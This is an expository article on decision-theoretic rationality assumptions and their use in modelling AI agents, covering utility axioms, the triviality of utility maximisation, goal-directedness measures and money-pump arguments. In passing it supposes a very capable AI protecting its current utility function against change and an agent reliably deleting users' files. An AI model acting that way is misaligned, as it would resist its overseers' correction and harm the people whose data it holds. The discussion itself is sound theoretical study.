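# Rationality assumptions in modelling AI agents whose choices may be incoherent

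## Preferences, utility functions and what a rationality assumption adds

In decision theory and AI research, an agent is anything that chooses among options, such as a shopper, a chess program or a language model picking which tool to call next. Nobody can observe every choice an agent might face, so people who model agents have to infer the rest from the choices they have observed. To do this, they assume some regularity in the choices, usually one they consider part of rationality. This is called a rationality assumption. For example, a model might assume that the agent never prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, or that one fixed set of goals lies behind everything it does. Models of AI agents usually include such an assumption, but trained systems often violate it in some situations while performing well in most.

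An AI agent's policy is the rule, learned or written, that maps its situation to an action or to a probability for each action. A policy can be a few lines of code or a network with billions of weights, and it need not contain preferences or goals. Observers use these terms to describe the policy, and the terms are useful only if the agent's choices are consistent in certain ways. Decision theorists worked out many of these consistency conditions in the mid-twentieth century, with human choosers in mind.

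### Preferences and utility

A ≽ B means that the agent ranks option A at least as high as option B. The agent strictly prefers A to B (A ≻ B) if A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not. It is indifferent between them (A ~ B) if both hold. These standard definitions, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), leave open what a ranking is. Some economists identify a preference with a disposition to choose, so preferring tea to coffee just means being disposed to pick tea when both are available. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice. The disagreement matters in practice for AI systems, because an observer can collect any number of their choices but has much weaker evidence about their judgements.

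A utility function assigns a number to each option so that u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when A is at least as preferred as B (A ≽ B). At this stage the numbers represent only the order of preference. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 describe the same ranking of three meals as scores of 1, 2 and 900, so averaging the scores makes no sense. For example, a coin flip between options with utilities 2 and 4 has an average utility of 3, and a coin flip between options with utilities 0 and 5 has an average of 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 doesn't change the ranking of the four options, but it raises the second average to 5, above the first.

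Utilities can be meaningfully averaged only if they are based on preferences over lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and one in Bangkok to one in Amsterdam. We can offer her a lottery that yields Cardiff with probability p and Amsterdam otherwise, and adjust p until she is indifferent between the lottery and Bangkok. If that happens at p = 3/4, Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. If we assign 0 to Amsterdam and 1 to Cardiff, Bangkok gets 3/4, and if we assign them 1 and 5, Bangkok gets 4. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as on a thermometer, but her preferences determine the relative sizes of the gaps.

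### The four axioms

The holiday procedure relies on several assumptions, for instance that some value of p makes her indifferent. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern stated the conditions that must hold for the procedure to work in general. Textbooks usually present them as four axioms.

Completeness requires that for any two options A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A. Someone choosing between two investment portfolios can probably meet this condition. It is much less clear that she can say whether two more people becoming literate is better than, worse than or exactly as good as two more people reaching sixty. If she neither ranks the two nor is indifferent, she has a preferential gap. On the view that preference is just choice, gaps cannot arise, because she has to pick something and whatever she picks counts as preferred. The economist Robert Aumann thought completeness the most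 questionable axiom of utility theory, because it requires comparisons between lotteries that a person will never meet in real life.

Transitivity is the condition that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. A car buyer might compare A with B on speed, B with C on safety, and A with C on looks, and so prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The philosopher Larry Temkin sees no reason why such preferences should be transitive. John Broome replies that the desirability of a fully described car cannot depend on which other car it is compared with. Someone could also exploit a buyer with circular preferences through a series of trades (a money pump). Whether or not these arguments succeed, a utility function can represent only transitive preferences, because the ordering of numbers is transitive: if u(A) ≥ u(B) and u(B) ≥ u(C), then u(A) ≥ u(C).

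Continuity requires that if A ≽ B ≽ C, there is some probability p at which the agent is indifferent between B and a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. Many people who say they would not accept any chance of death for $10 will still cross a road to pick up a $10 note, which carries a very small risk of death. An agent that refused every such gamble, however small the risk, would violate continuity.

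Independence is the condition that if A ≽ B, then mixing both with the same third option, in the same proportion, leaves the comparison as it was. Someone who prefers the train to the bus should still pick the train if a coin will decide whether she travels by the option she picked or has to walk. Put like that it seems hard to deny, and yet people depart from it in a well-known example due to the economist Maurice Allais. One ticket will come up out of a hundred. In the first choice, L₂ pays $2,400 for certain, while L₁ pays nothing on one ticket, $2,500 on 33 tickets and $2,400 on the remaining 66. In the second choice those 66 tickets pay nothing either way: L₄ pays $2,400 on the other 34 tickets, and L₃ pays $2,500 on 33 of them and nothing on the last. Many people take L₂ and then L₃. If they were maximising expected utility, the first choice would mean

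0.34 u($2,400) > 0.33 u($2,500) + 0.01 u($0)

and the second would mean the same inequality with the sign turned round. No assignment of utilities to these amounts of money satisfies both.

### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability. Take a finite set of outcomes and every lottery that one can build from them, including lotteries whose prizes are lotteries. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over these lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u on the outcomes such that the agent ranks L at least as high as M exactly when the expected utility of L is at least that of M. The function is unique up to the choice of zero and unit. (Some statements of the theorem list as a further axiom that only the final probabilities matter,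 and not how many stages of chance produce them.)

The proof generalises the holiday procedure. Completeness and transitivity let us rank the outcomes, and we give the worst a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. By continuity, the agent is indifferent between each outcome in between and some gamble between the best and the worst. The chance of the best outcome in that gamble becomes the outcome's utility. Independence then lets us replace each prize in a lottery with its matching gamble, which reduces the lottery to a single chance of getting the best outcome rather than the worst. That chance equals the lottery's expected utility, and the agent prefers a higher chance to a lower one.

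The theorem is a conditional, and gives no reason to think that any person, firm or neural network satisfies the axioms. It also doesn't imply that an agent which satisfies them has a utility function stored inside it. Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, explains that theorists say only that such an agent "can be represented as" a maximiser because the utility is a numerical description of its preferences and need not correspond to anything the agent recognises. For example, a table that lists the preferred option in every pair among ten options may fit a ranking perfectly without containing any numbers. Conversely, a program that stores a utility for each outcome but makes errors in computing expectations will violate the axioms.

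There is some disagreement about how much a good fit reveals about an agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* discuss Leonard Savage's later theorem, which derives the agent's probabilities as well as its utilities from its preferences. The derived functions need not be the agent's actual beliefs and desires, and another formula might match its psychology better. Still, the notes suggest that inference to the best explanation favours treating the fit as a discovery about the agent. That seems reasonable for a person who can also talk about what she wants, but for a trained network it is a hypothesis about the mechanism that choices alone will not settle.

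### Norm, description and prediction

People use the same axiom in three ways, and evidence that bears on one use may be irrelevant to another. As a norm, transitivity is a claim about how an agent ought to choose. As a description, it is a claim about how some agent does choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) distinguishes this descriptive project from the normative one. As a tool for prediction, transitivity is a simplification that is justified if it forecasts unseen choices well enough, even where it is false in detail.

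Allais's example shows the difference between expected utility theory as a norm and as a description of how people choose. Savage, one of the founders of the theory, made the choices that violate independence, then decided on reflection that he had made a mistake and changed his mind. According to Stefánsson, the dominant view among economists is still that the theory holds as a norm, even where they have to give it up to explain what people do. Violations by people or language models do not refute a norm, and an argument that a rational agent must have transitive preferences is not evidence that a particular system has them.

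People's choices are mostly transitive, but how closely they fit transitivity is disputed. Bell, Raiffa and Tversky, in *Descriptive, Normative, and Prescriptive Interactions in Decision Making*, hold that people usually choose transitively but that most individuals occasionally do not, perhaps because different pairs of options bring different attributes to mind. *Transitivity of preferences* (2011) re-examined Amos Tversky's 1969 data and more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and found no unambiguous evidence of violations. Transitivity is hard to test because a chooser whose answers to the same question vary will produce some cycles by chance.

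Choices can also depend on how the options are worded. Bell and colleagues report an experiment in which patients, students and physicians imagined having lung cancer and chose between two treatments based on the same figures. When told how many patients died at each stage, 61% preferred treatment B, compared with 37% when told how many survived. Anyone testing whether choices fit a single ranking first has to decide whether two descriptions of a treatment count as one option or two.

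In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested language models on each of the four axioms. For completeness, they asked every question twice with the options in swapped order, and counted a changed answer or a reply such as "incomparable" as a violation. For transitivity, they asked about every pair from a set of three options, such as telling a lie that saves a life, staying silent so that a person dies, and telling a truth that leads to a death. For continuity, they offered a choice between a certain $20 and a lottery that paid $30 with probability p% and $10 otherwise. They raised p from 0 to 100 in steps of 5 and checked whether the model's choice switched exactly once. For independence, they mixed the same lottery into both options. Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that did not.

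These tests measure somewhat different things from the axioms they are named after. If the model changes its answer when the options are swapped, it may be favouring whichever option comes first, which is not a preferential gap. In the continuity and independence tests, the prompt told the model to maximise its monetary gain, so a pass shows that the model can apply a goal it is given, but gives little evidence about whether it has stable preferences of its own.

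The predictive use is most common in economics. According to Bell and colleagues, economists fill their models with utility maximisers while knowing that most or all real people are not coherent enough to qualify. They hope that the market-level results will hold even where the assumptions about individuals fail. Part of the argument is that if behaviour strayed too far from the model, somebody would profit from the discrepancy until it shrank. Some economists explicitly accept the forecasts while rejecting the psychology. Philosophers object that we often want to say a person chose something *because* it had the highest expected utility for her, and a formula that merely fits her choices does not justify that explanation.

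### What transitivity buys

We can measure how much an axiom narrows predictions by counting the patterns of choice it rules out. Suppose an agent makes a strict choice from every pair in a set of options, with no ties. Ten options form 45 pairs, and each choice can go either way, so there are 2⁴⁵, or about 3.5 × 10¹³, possible patterns. If the choices are transitive, the pattern must match one of the 10! = 3,628,800 rankings of the options. Transitivity therefore rules out all but about one pattern in 9.7 million.

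| Options | Pairs | Patterns of strict choice | Rankings | Share of patterns that are transitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 24 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 | 11.7% |
| 10 | 45 | about 3.5 × 10¹³ | 3,628,800 | about 0.00001% |

The rationality assumption reduces the number of questions an observer needs to ask. Ten options form 45 pairs, and without the assumption, knowing the agent's choices for 44 of them doesn't help predict the last. If the observer makes the assumption, 22 well-chosen comparisons are always enough to rank the options, and the ranking determines the other 23 choices. If the observer happens to ask about each pair of neighbours in the ranking, nine comparisons determine the other 36.

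As the first row of the table shows, only two of the eight possible patterns of choice among three options are cycles, so an agent that flips a coin for every choice passes 75% of triples on average. A transitivity score that is simply the share of triples passed, such as the one Tak and colleagues use, should be compared with that baseline. A score of 90% is only three fifths of the way from coin-flipping to perfect consistency. If the agent chooses between every pair of ten options, it cannot score below two thirds, because at most 40 of the 120 triples can be cycles. If the agent may also reply "indifferent" and picks among the three replies at random, the baseline falls to 48%, because 13 of the 27 possible patterns are transitive.

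A high score does not guarantee good predictions either. A policy might follow one ranking of ten options on 44 pairs and reverse the last, choosing the bottom option over the top one. It would pass the transitivity test on 112 of 120 triples, or 93%. An observer who asks about the nine pairs of neighbours in the ranking recovers the ranking and predicts 35 of the other 36 choices correctly. A second observer also asks about nine pairs, but one of them is the reversed pair. She sees the bottom option beat the top one, concludes by transitivity that it beats everything, and gets eight of her 36 predictions wrong. Both observers study the same policy and assume transitivity, so their accuracy differs only because they asked about different pairs.

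## When saying that an agent maximises utility rules anything out

Transitivity constrains an agent's choices among ten options because each option appears in nine pairs, so the agent's choices in some pairs limit its choices in others. But an agent that acts over time may never face the same option twice. An observer can then describe anything it does as maximising some utility function, which is known as the triviality problem.

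The problem matters for AI because of an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, which Richard Ngo quotes in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). Yudkowsky argues that incoherent behaviour wastes something a better strategy would keep, so strong enough optimisation should remove any incoherence that people could predict in advance. Many readers concluded that a very capable AI system will maximise expected utility, and therefore that it will pursue some goal, perhaps a dangerous one. The triviality problem affects the step from maximising expected utility to pursuing a goal.

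### The twitching robot

Suppose we know what an agent's policy does after every possible history of events. Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018) shows how to construct a utility function that this policy maximises. For every history h and action a, let U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after h, and 0 otherwise. The policy gets 1 at every step, and any policy that acts differently gets less.

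Take a robot that can twitch or stay still each second, and always twitches. Over three seconds there are eight possible sequences of movements. Under Shah's function, three twitches score 3 and every other sequence scores 2 or less, so the robot is a perfect maximiser. A robot that never moves is a perfect maximiser too, once we give the points to staying still. So is one that follows a sequence somebody drew up by flipping coins, such as twitch, still, twitch. Each of the eight sequences is the unique best for some utility function, and learning that a robot maximises utility doesn't exclude any of them. (If we give every history the same number, all policies are maximal, including those that flip coins as they go.)

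None of this means that the robot wants to twitch. Suppose its battery holds enough charge for three twitches, and that it could spend one second plugging itself in and then twitch for the rest of a ten-second run. A robot trying to twitch as much as possible would plug itself in and twitch nine times. Ours twitches three times and stops, so it doesn't maximise the number of twitches. It doesn't maximise Shah's step-by-step score either, because plugging itself in would earn more points. That score works only if the agent gets the same number of steps whatever it does. To cover the battery case, we have to score whole histories, with 1 for "three twitches, then a flat battery" and 0 for everything else. The robot maximises this function, but it has no tendency to protect its power supply.

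*Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* lists Shah's other examples of behaviour that is not directed at a goal. One agent always picks the action whose name starts with the letter "A". Another follows a policy that assigns a randomly generated action to every history. Both maximise a utility function in the same sense as the robot does.

The four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem are demanding, but they rule out little here because, as Shah explains, most of them are about lotteries. If the world is deterministic and we know the policy, we see one history and no lotteries. The only remaining requirement is that preferences over histories be transitive, and we can satisfy it by putting the history that happened at the top of the ranking.

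### Whether two options are the same

According to Ngo, the problem arises because the axioms apply to an agent's preferences at a single moment, while an observer sees a series of actions, with the agent's situation changing after each one. The axioms also cover preferences between options the agent will never be offered. We have to decide what the agent is choosing between before we can call a series of actions coherent or incoherent.

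An agent may be choosing between states of the world at an instant or between entire courses of events. Suppose a traveller pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco, although she could have stayed put at any point. If she is choosing between states, and each city has a fixed value per day, no set of values makes this optimal, because staying in the city with the highest value is better than paying to leave it. If she is choosing between courses of events, she may simply prefer those in which she travels in a circle, and be willing to pay $150 for one.

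The theorems don't determine which of these to use, and Ngo finds problems with requiring preferences over states, because some reasonable goals are not about the state of the world at any one time. Someone might want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years, and there may be no moment when the surviving records show whether she succeeded. A musician may want to play a whole song, and would not be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing he had played the rest. People who keep promises or follow moral rules also care about how a result came about. The theorems also don't require an agent to keep the same utility function over time, though Ngo expects a very capable system would usually protect the one it has.

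Even if we accept the restriction to states, the traveller never returns to the state she left, because she is older and has new memories. If those differences count, she has chosen between new options at every step, and no series of choices can show that she is incoherent. We normally ignore such details. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, we call that inconsistent, even though the second offer leads to a state in which they remember refusing the first. But we choose to ignore that memory, and the axioms allow an agent to care about it a great deal. Ngo concludes that formal coherence is a poor predictor of real behaviour and that it would be better to talk about goal-directedness, which is openly subjective. He later added a note that he no longer trusted his two definitions but stood by the broad argument.

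The same move removes any preference cycle. Suppose an agent picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. If we count "A when B was on offer" and "A when C was on offer" as different options, there are six options instead of three, and each appears in only one choice. We can then remove the cycle by assigning a utility of 1 to the three options the agent picked and 0 to the three it turned down. But ten options become 90 in this way, and every possible pattern of choice is transitive, so we can no longer predict anything.

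Sometimes the finer description is clearly right. John Broome gives the example of Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to climbing in the Alps because climbing frightens him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him. Yet he prefers climbing to staying at home, because he thinks it cowardly to stay at home when he could be climbing. For Maurice, staying at home after turning down the Alps is worse than staying at home after turning down Rome. Broome's rule is that we should treat two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. This allows Maurice's distinction, if cowardice is a reasonable thing to care about, but not one based on, say, which option appeared on the left of the screen.

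Broome's rule works as a norm for people because we have views about which differences are worth caring about. It is harder to use for predicting what an AI system will do. A trained network may respond reliably to a difference that no sensible person would care about, and an observer who ignores that difference will call the network incoherent even though its behaviour is predictable.

### Restricting the utility function

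The construction shows that some utility function always fits, but most of the functions it produces are bizarre. Katja Grace replies in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (AI Impacts, 2021) that coherence can make some behaviours more likely than others without excluding any. The size of this effect depends on which utility functions we find plausible before observing the agent. If we think an agent probably cares about money and is much less likely to care about travelling in circles, learning that it maximises utility should make us expect fewer $150 round trips.

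Saying that an agent maximises utility can rule out some behaviour if we allow only utility functions over outcomes or resources named in advance. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* argues that every system counts as a maximiser only if we use a trivial notion of resources or outcomes. An agent that maximises its money, for example, does not pay three fares to end up where it started, and a money pump counts as a real loss. But we still need a reason to think that the agent cares about the resource. A person who buys a ticket to Paris and a ticket home has also paid twice to end up where she began, and as AI Impacts points out, nobody has exploited her.

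For AI systems, the reason may come from training. If developers reward an agent only for the finished state of a task and penalise it for using time or computation, training will tend to remove detours. This is a good argument, but it depends on facts about the training process and how well the trained behaviour generalises. Shah argues in the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay that some assumption beyond coherence is needed. The argument from training may also fail for a system that developers train to follow rules or to finish within a fixed time, because those requirements concern how the agent reaches the outcome.

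Another option is to require the utility function to be simple. According to *Bridging expected utility maximization and optimization*, expected utility theory seems to predict nothing by itself, but becomes weakly predictive when combined with some measure of complexity. If an agent goes through a maze and turns left or right at each of 1,000 junctions, a list of its turns takes 1,000 bits. A utility function of Shah's kind takes just as many, because it restates the list. But if the agent always takes the shortest route to the exit and we already have a map, "reach the exit quickly" can replace the whole list.

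Simplicity alone does not exclude the twitching robot. "One point per twitch" is about as simple as a utility function can be, and it fits the robot's behaviour until the battery runs out. But unlike the maze agent's utility function, the robot's is no shorter than a direct description of its behaviour, "it twitches". A useful simplicity condition therefore has to compare the goal with the simplest direct description of the behaviour. The result will also depend on the language used for the descriptions, since a goal that takes three words in English may take thousands of lines of code.

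We can also require the goal to predict choices that we have not seen. Shah's function fails this test because we cannot write down its value in a new situation without already knowing what the policy does there. "Reach the exit quickly" passes if the agent finds a new route after we block a corridor. *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that a system can maximise some utility function without pursuing a goal, but argues that if it is a good idea for you to model a system as a maximiser, its behaviour will seem goal-directed to you. On this view, goal-directedness depends on the observer and comes in degrees, which suggests that we could measure it.

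### How much better than chance a goal predicts

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes such a measure, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. MEG measures how much better we can predict a policy's behaviour by supposing that it pursues a given goal than by supposing that it acts at random.

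To calculate it, we first need to know what behaviour a goal predicts. A mouse that wants cheese might be good or bad at getting it, so MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of success that is possible. For each level, they take the most random policy that achieves it, so as not to assume anything about the mouse beyond its goal and its competence. (These policies follow the Boltzmann formula, which gives better actions a higher probability.) They then pick whichever of these model policies best predicts the real one:

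MEG = max over m of E[ Σ ( log m(d | s) − log 1/n ) ]

Here m is a model policy, m(d | s) is the probability that m assigns to d, the action the agent takes in situation s, and n is the number of actions available. The sum runs over the agent's decisions, and E is the average over what the real policy does.

In the simplest example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end, on the left or right with equal probability. It sees the cheese and goes one way or the other. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 90% of the time. The best model policy also does this 90% of the time, and with logarithms to base 2 its average score is

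0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ −0.47

Guessing at random scores log₂ ½ = −1. The difference, 0.53 bits, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese. In the paper's example, the mouse succeeds 80% of the time, so its goal-directedness is 0.19 with natural logarithms, or 0.28 bits.

| Goes towards the cheese | Goes away from it | MEG in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.03 |
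| 80% | 20% | 0.28 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.53 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.92 |
| 100% | 0% | 1 |

A mouse that avoids the cheese 90% of the time also scores 0.53. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they want to measure how unlikely it is that a policy's results on some utility function are accidental, and a mouse that nearly always goes the wrong way must be responding to where the cheese is. They say such policies could be given a negative score, but that they left the sign out for simplicity. Anyone who uses MEG to assess risk would have to restore the sign, since a high score for "the user's files survive" could come from an agent that protects the files or from one that reliably deletes them.

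MEG has other desirable properties. Multiplying the utilities by a nonzero constant, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change the score. A policy that cannot affect the cheese scores 0 with respect to it. The maximum score grows with the number of decisions and the number of actions available at each, so ten two-way choices can score up to 10 bits. A longer task can therefore provide more evidence, but raw scores from tasks of different lengths are not comparable.

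If we don't know what the agent's goal is, we can name the variables it might care about and search for the utility function over them that gives the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues computed both this score and the score for the official goal in a small grid world, where an agent has to reach a goal square while the wind sometimes blows it towards a cliff. Both scores fell as they made the agent act at random more often. When they enlarged the goal region from one square to as many as four, the score for the official goal fell, because more policies did well and success was therefore weaker evidence of trying. The score from the search stayed higher, because the best policy went to the nearest goal squares, and a goal of just those squares predicted it better than the official one.

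### What the score depends on

The twitching robot's score depends on which variables we choose. If we measure its goal-directedness towards its own movements, it scores the maximum of 1 bit per second, as does any other policy that never acts at random. If we instead use the position of some cheese that it cannot move, it scores 0. MEG therefore avoids triviality only if we first restrict utility to something other than the agent's actions. MacDermott and colleagues say this too, and add that for the same reason there would be little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces. But if we leave out the variable the agent cares about, a strongly goal-directed policy can look aimless.

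The choice of variables also determines how MEG scores a policy that is consistent in most situations but not in others. Suppose a second mouse always goes towards the cheese when a light is green, which is 90% of the time, and always goes away from it when the light is red. If we consider only the cheese, this mouse scores 0.53 bits, the same as a mouse that makes random mistakes 10% of the time. If the utility can also depend on the light, the second mouse scores the full 1 bit, since "cheese under green, no cheese under red" predicts every move. An observer who knows only the first score might expect occasional random errors, but in a room where the light is always red, the mouse would always go away from the cheese.

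MEG averages over the situations that a policy actually encounters. MacDermott and colleagues note that two almost identical policies can therefore get very different scores if their first moves lead them to different parts of the environment. They also prove that if an agent can influence a final result only through an intermediate one, it scores at least as high for the intermediate result as for the final one. This helps an observer who can watch an agent for only a day, because an agent directed at next week's outcome will also look directed at tomorrow's. But it also means that MEG cannot distinguish an agent's goal from the intermediate results it needs to reach that goal.

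Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, try to measure a policy's goal-directedness without naming a goal. They compare two ways to produce a policy. Someone could pick one at random from all policies, or pick a reward function at random and then find a policy that is nearly optimal for it. A policy's goal-directedness is how many times more likely it is under the second process than under the first. A stricter version uses sparse rewards, which are close to zero almost everywhere, because an agent usually has to plan further ahead to earn them.

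They estimated the ratio by training a classifier to tell the two kinds of policy apart. In 10,000 small random environments, each with ten states and four actions per state, the most informative feature was whether the policy took actions that left it in the same state. Policies that the classifier rated as goal-directed took such actions less often and visited states from which they could reach more other states. A robot that twitches in place would score low on this test without anyone having to decide what its goal might be, but the test would also underrate an agent whose goal was to stay where it is.

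Xu and Rivera then tested a language model, LLaMA-2-7B. They fine-tuned some copies on maths problems with feedback on one random token (a word or part of a word) per text, and others with feedback on every token. A classifier that used the models' internal activations could tell the two groups apart, and it still worked on copies fine-tuned on a different set of maths problems. It placed models with feedback on ten tokens between the two groups. This is evidence that the density of feedback leaves a detectable trace in a network. It is weak evidence about goals, because predicting one token of a maths solution does not require any planning, and the experiment did not check whether the models with sparse feedback pursued anything more persistently than the others.

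To apply MEG to a language model that acts as an agent, we would have to choose variables outside its text, such as whether a program passes its tests or which files remain on a server. According to MacDermott and colleagues, the calculation also requires running various policies in the same environment, so logs of the agent's past behaviour are not enough. They add that the calculation may be intractable with many variables, and their experiments used a grid of 40 squares.

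## Cyclic preferences and the argument from exploitation

If we assume that an agent cares about money or another resource we can name, we can measure how much of it the agent loses through circular preferences. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $1 to swap any option for one it prefers. It starts with A and $100, and a trader offers it C for A, then B for C, then A for B. The agent accepts all three swaps and ends with A and $97.

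| Swap | Why the agent accepts | What it then holds |
|---|---|---|
| A for C | It prefers C to A | C and $99 |
| C for B | It prefers B to C | B and $98 |
| B for A | It prefers A to B | A and $97 |

The agent has A again and is $3 poorer. Nothing in its preferences stops the trader from starting over, and after 33 rounds the agent has $1 left.

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), describes someone whose preferences run in a circle like the car buyer's. An academic in 1955 can choose a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 or an assistant professorship at $6,000. The difference in pay between neighbouring ranks is small, so she chooses the more prestigious post. The difference between the top and bottom ranks is large enough that she chooses the higher pay. She therefore prefers full to associate, associate to assistant, and assistant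 to full. If a dean charges her $20 each time she switches to a contract she prefers, after three switches she has paid $60 and is back at her original offer.

### What the pump assumes

The argument works only if the agent's preferences stay the same throughout the swaps. If they change between swaps, the agent may want different things at different times rather than have cyclic preferences.

To be exploited, an agent with cyclic preferences also has to want each swap by some margin that the trader can charge for. Gustafsson assumes that if you prefer X to Y, there is a slightly worse version of X that you still prefer to Y. A short forum post, *Intransitive Preferences You Can’t Pump*, describes an agent for which this fails. It always takes A over B when the swap is free, but never for any price the trader is able to charge. The trader could ask for a tiny chance of a dollar instead, but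 there is a limit to how small a chance anyone can physically produce. The agent would go round the cycle as often as we liked, but only for free. According to the post, this probably has no practical importance, because such an agent is almost indistinguishable from one that is indifferent between the three options.

The exploitation argument requires that the A the agent ends with count as the same option as the A it started with. An agent that distinguishes "A" from "A after three trades" has no cycle in its preferences, and as we have seen, redescribing options in this way can make any behaviour seem coherent. Gustafsson rules out such redescriptions with a principle close to Broome's rule about which differences make options distinct.

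An agent with cyclic preferences can be exploited only if somebody offers it the right trades. Gustafsson needs only the possibility of such offers, because he is asking whether cyclic preferences are irrational, and avoiding exploiters by luck does not make an agent rational. He also requires the agent to know the whole sequence of offers in advance, since losing to someone who knows more than you do need not be a sign of irrationality. Predictions about an AI system depend on other facts, such as how often it will meet offers like these and how much it will lose by accepting them.

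### Choosing in sequence

The agent in the table chooses myopically, which means it judges each swap as if it were its last choice. A foresighted agent (often called sophisticated) starts from the last offer and works backwards. It sees that at the third swap it would pay to turn B into A. Accepting the second swap would therefore leave it with A and $97, while refusing would leave it with C and $99, which it prefers, so it would refuse. Accepting the first swap would then leave it with C and $99, which it prefers to A and $100. It therefore accepts the first swap and refuses the second, paying $1 in total for an item it prefers to A.

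Gustafsson designed another pump for agents like this. The agent again has A. The trader first offers to go away for $1. If the agent refuses, he offers B for A at no charge, and if it refuses that too, he offers C for A at no charge. Accepting any offer ends the trading. The agent reasons from the last offer to the first:

| Offer | Result of accepting | Result of refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
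| Third: C for A | C | A | Accept |
| Second: B for A | B | C, from the third offer | Accept |
| First: $1 to end the trading | A, $1 poorer | B, from the second offer | Accept |

The agent pays $1 to keep A, which it could have kept for free by refusing all three offers. It pays because it expects to trade A away later if it doesn't. If small payments leave its preferences unchanged, the trader can add more offers until the first one costs over $1,000,000. The pump also avoids a common objection to reasoning backwards, that an agent that has just made a mistake may have no reason to trust its next choice. Here every choice the reasoning recommends ends the trading, so the agent only has to trust itself at points it can reach without making a mistake.

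A resolute agent adopts a plan and keeps to it even when it would otherwise have chosen differently. If it plans to refuse every offer, it keeps A and all its money in both pumps.

| Agent | Three swaps at $1 each | Payment up front |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | A, $3 poorer | C, nothing paid |
| Foresighted | C, $1 poorer | A, $1 poorer |
| Resolute, refusing everything | A, nothing paid | A, nothing paid |

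The money pump that exploits a foresighted agent fails against a myopic one. The myopic agent won't pay $1 for what it already has, won't swap A for B, and finally takes C for free. To exploit an agent, a trader therefore has to know how it chooses as well as what it prefers.

Gustafsson rejects all six versions of resolute choice he finds in the literature as replies to money pumps. If the agent refuses C while still preferring it to A, it is choosing against its preferences. If adopting the plan changes its preferences so that it no longer wants C, it has escaped by giving up the cycle, which is what the argument is meant to show it should do. If the plan makes it unable to accept C, it has bound itself, which was not an option in the original problem. The agent might also value keeping to a plan for its own sake, but Gustafsson thinks this is irrational because the reasons for adopting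 the plan no longer apply when it is time to carry it out. In these replies, he assumes that the rational choice at any point depends only on what the agent can still get from there.

These objections concern how an agent ought to choose, and an AI system might be resolute anyway. Developers can write a program that fixes a plan at the start and carries it out, and training may produce such an agent if keeping to plans earns more reward. An agent that never loses money this way may therefore still have cyclic preferences.

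### Acyclicity, transitivity and independence

The pumps so far support acyclicity, the condition that strict preferences never run in a loop. Transitivity is more demanding. Suppose someone who cares only about taste cannot tell coffee with one lump of sugar from coffee with two, or two lumps from three, but prefers three lumps to one. She is indifferent between one and two and between two and three, so transitivity requires her to be indifferent between one and three. Her preferences violate transitivity but contain no loop of strict preferences, and the trader cannot charge her for a swap she is indifferent to.

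One of Gustafsson's ways of extending the argument to people like her uses gambles. For the coffee drinker, we can build them from one roll of a die:

| Gamble | Roll of 1 or 2 | Roll of 3 or 4 | Roll of 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | 3 lumps | 1 lump | 2 lumps |
| G₂ | 1 lump | 2 lumps | 3 lumps |
| G₃ | 2 lumps | 3 lumps | 1 lump |

On a roll of 1 or 2, G₁ gives her a cup she prefers to the one from G₂. On any other roll she is indifferent between the two cups. So it seems she should prefer G₁ to G₂ and, by the same reasoning, G₂ to G₃ and G₃ to G₁. Her preferences now form a cycle, and the trader can pump her. She could resist by refusing to compare the gambles roll by roll. Each gamble gives her each cup with probability one third, so all three are the same if she looks only at the probabilities.

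Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity also assume completeness, so they don't cover an agent that prefers A to B and B to C but has a preferential gap between A and C. This limits what the arguments can establish about utility functions, which require completeness as well as transitivity.

Independence concerns lotteries, so a money pump that exploits violations of it needs a chance event. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky uses a simplified version of Allais's choices. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, yet prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first one preceded by a coin flip that pays nothing on heads. Yudkowsky imagines a switch that selects the prize and is set to $1 million a minute before the coin flip. You pay a penny to move the switch to the $5 million gamble. If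 the coin comes up tails, you now prefer the certain $1 million and pay another penny to move the switch back.

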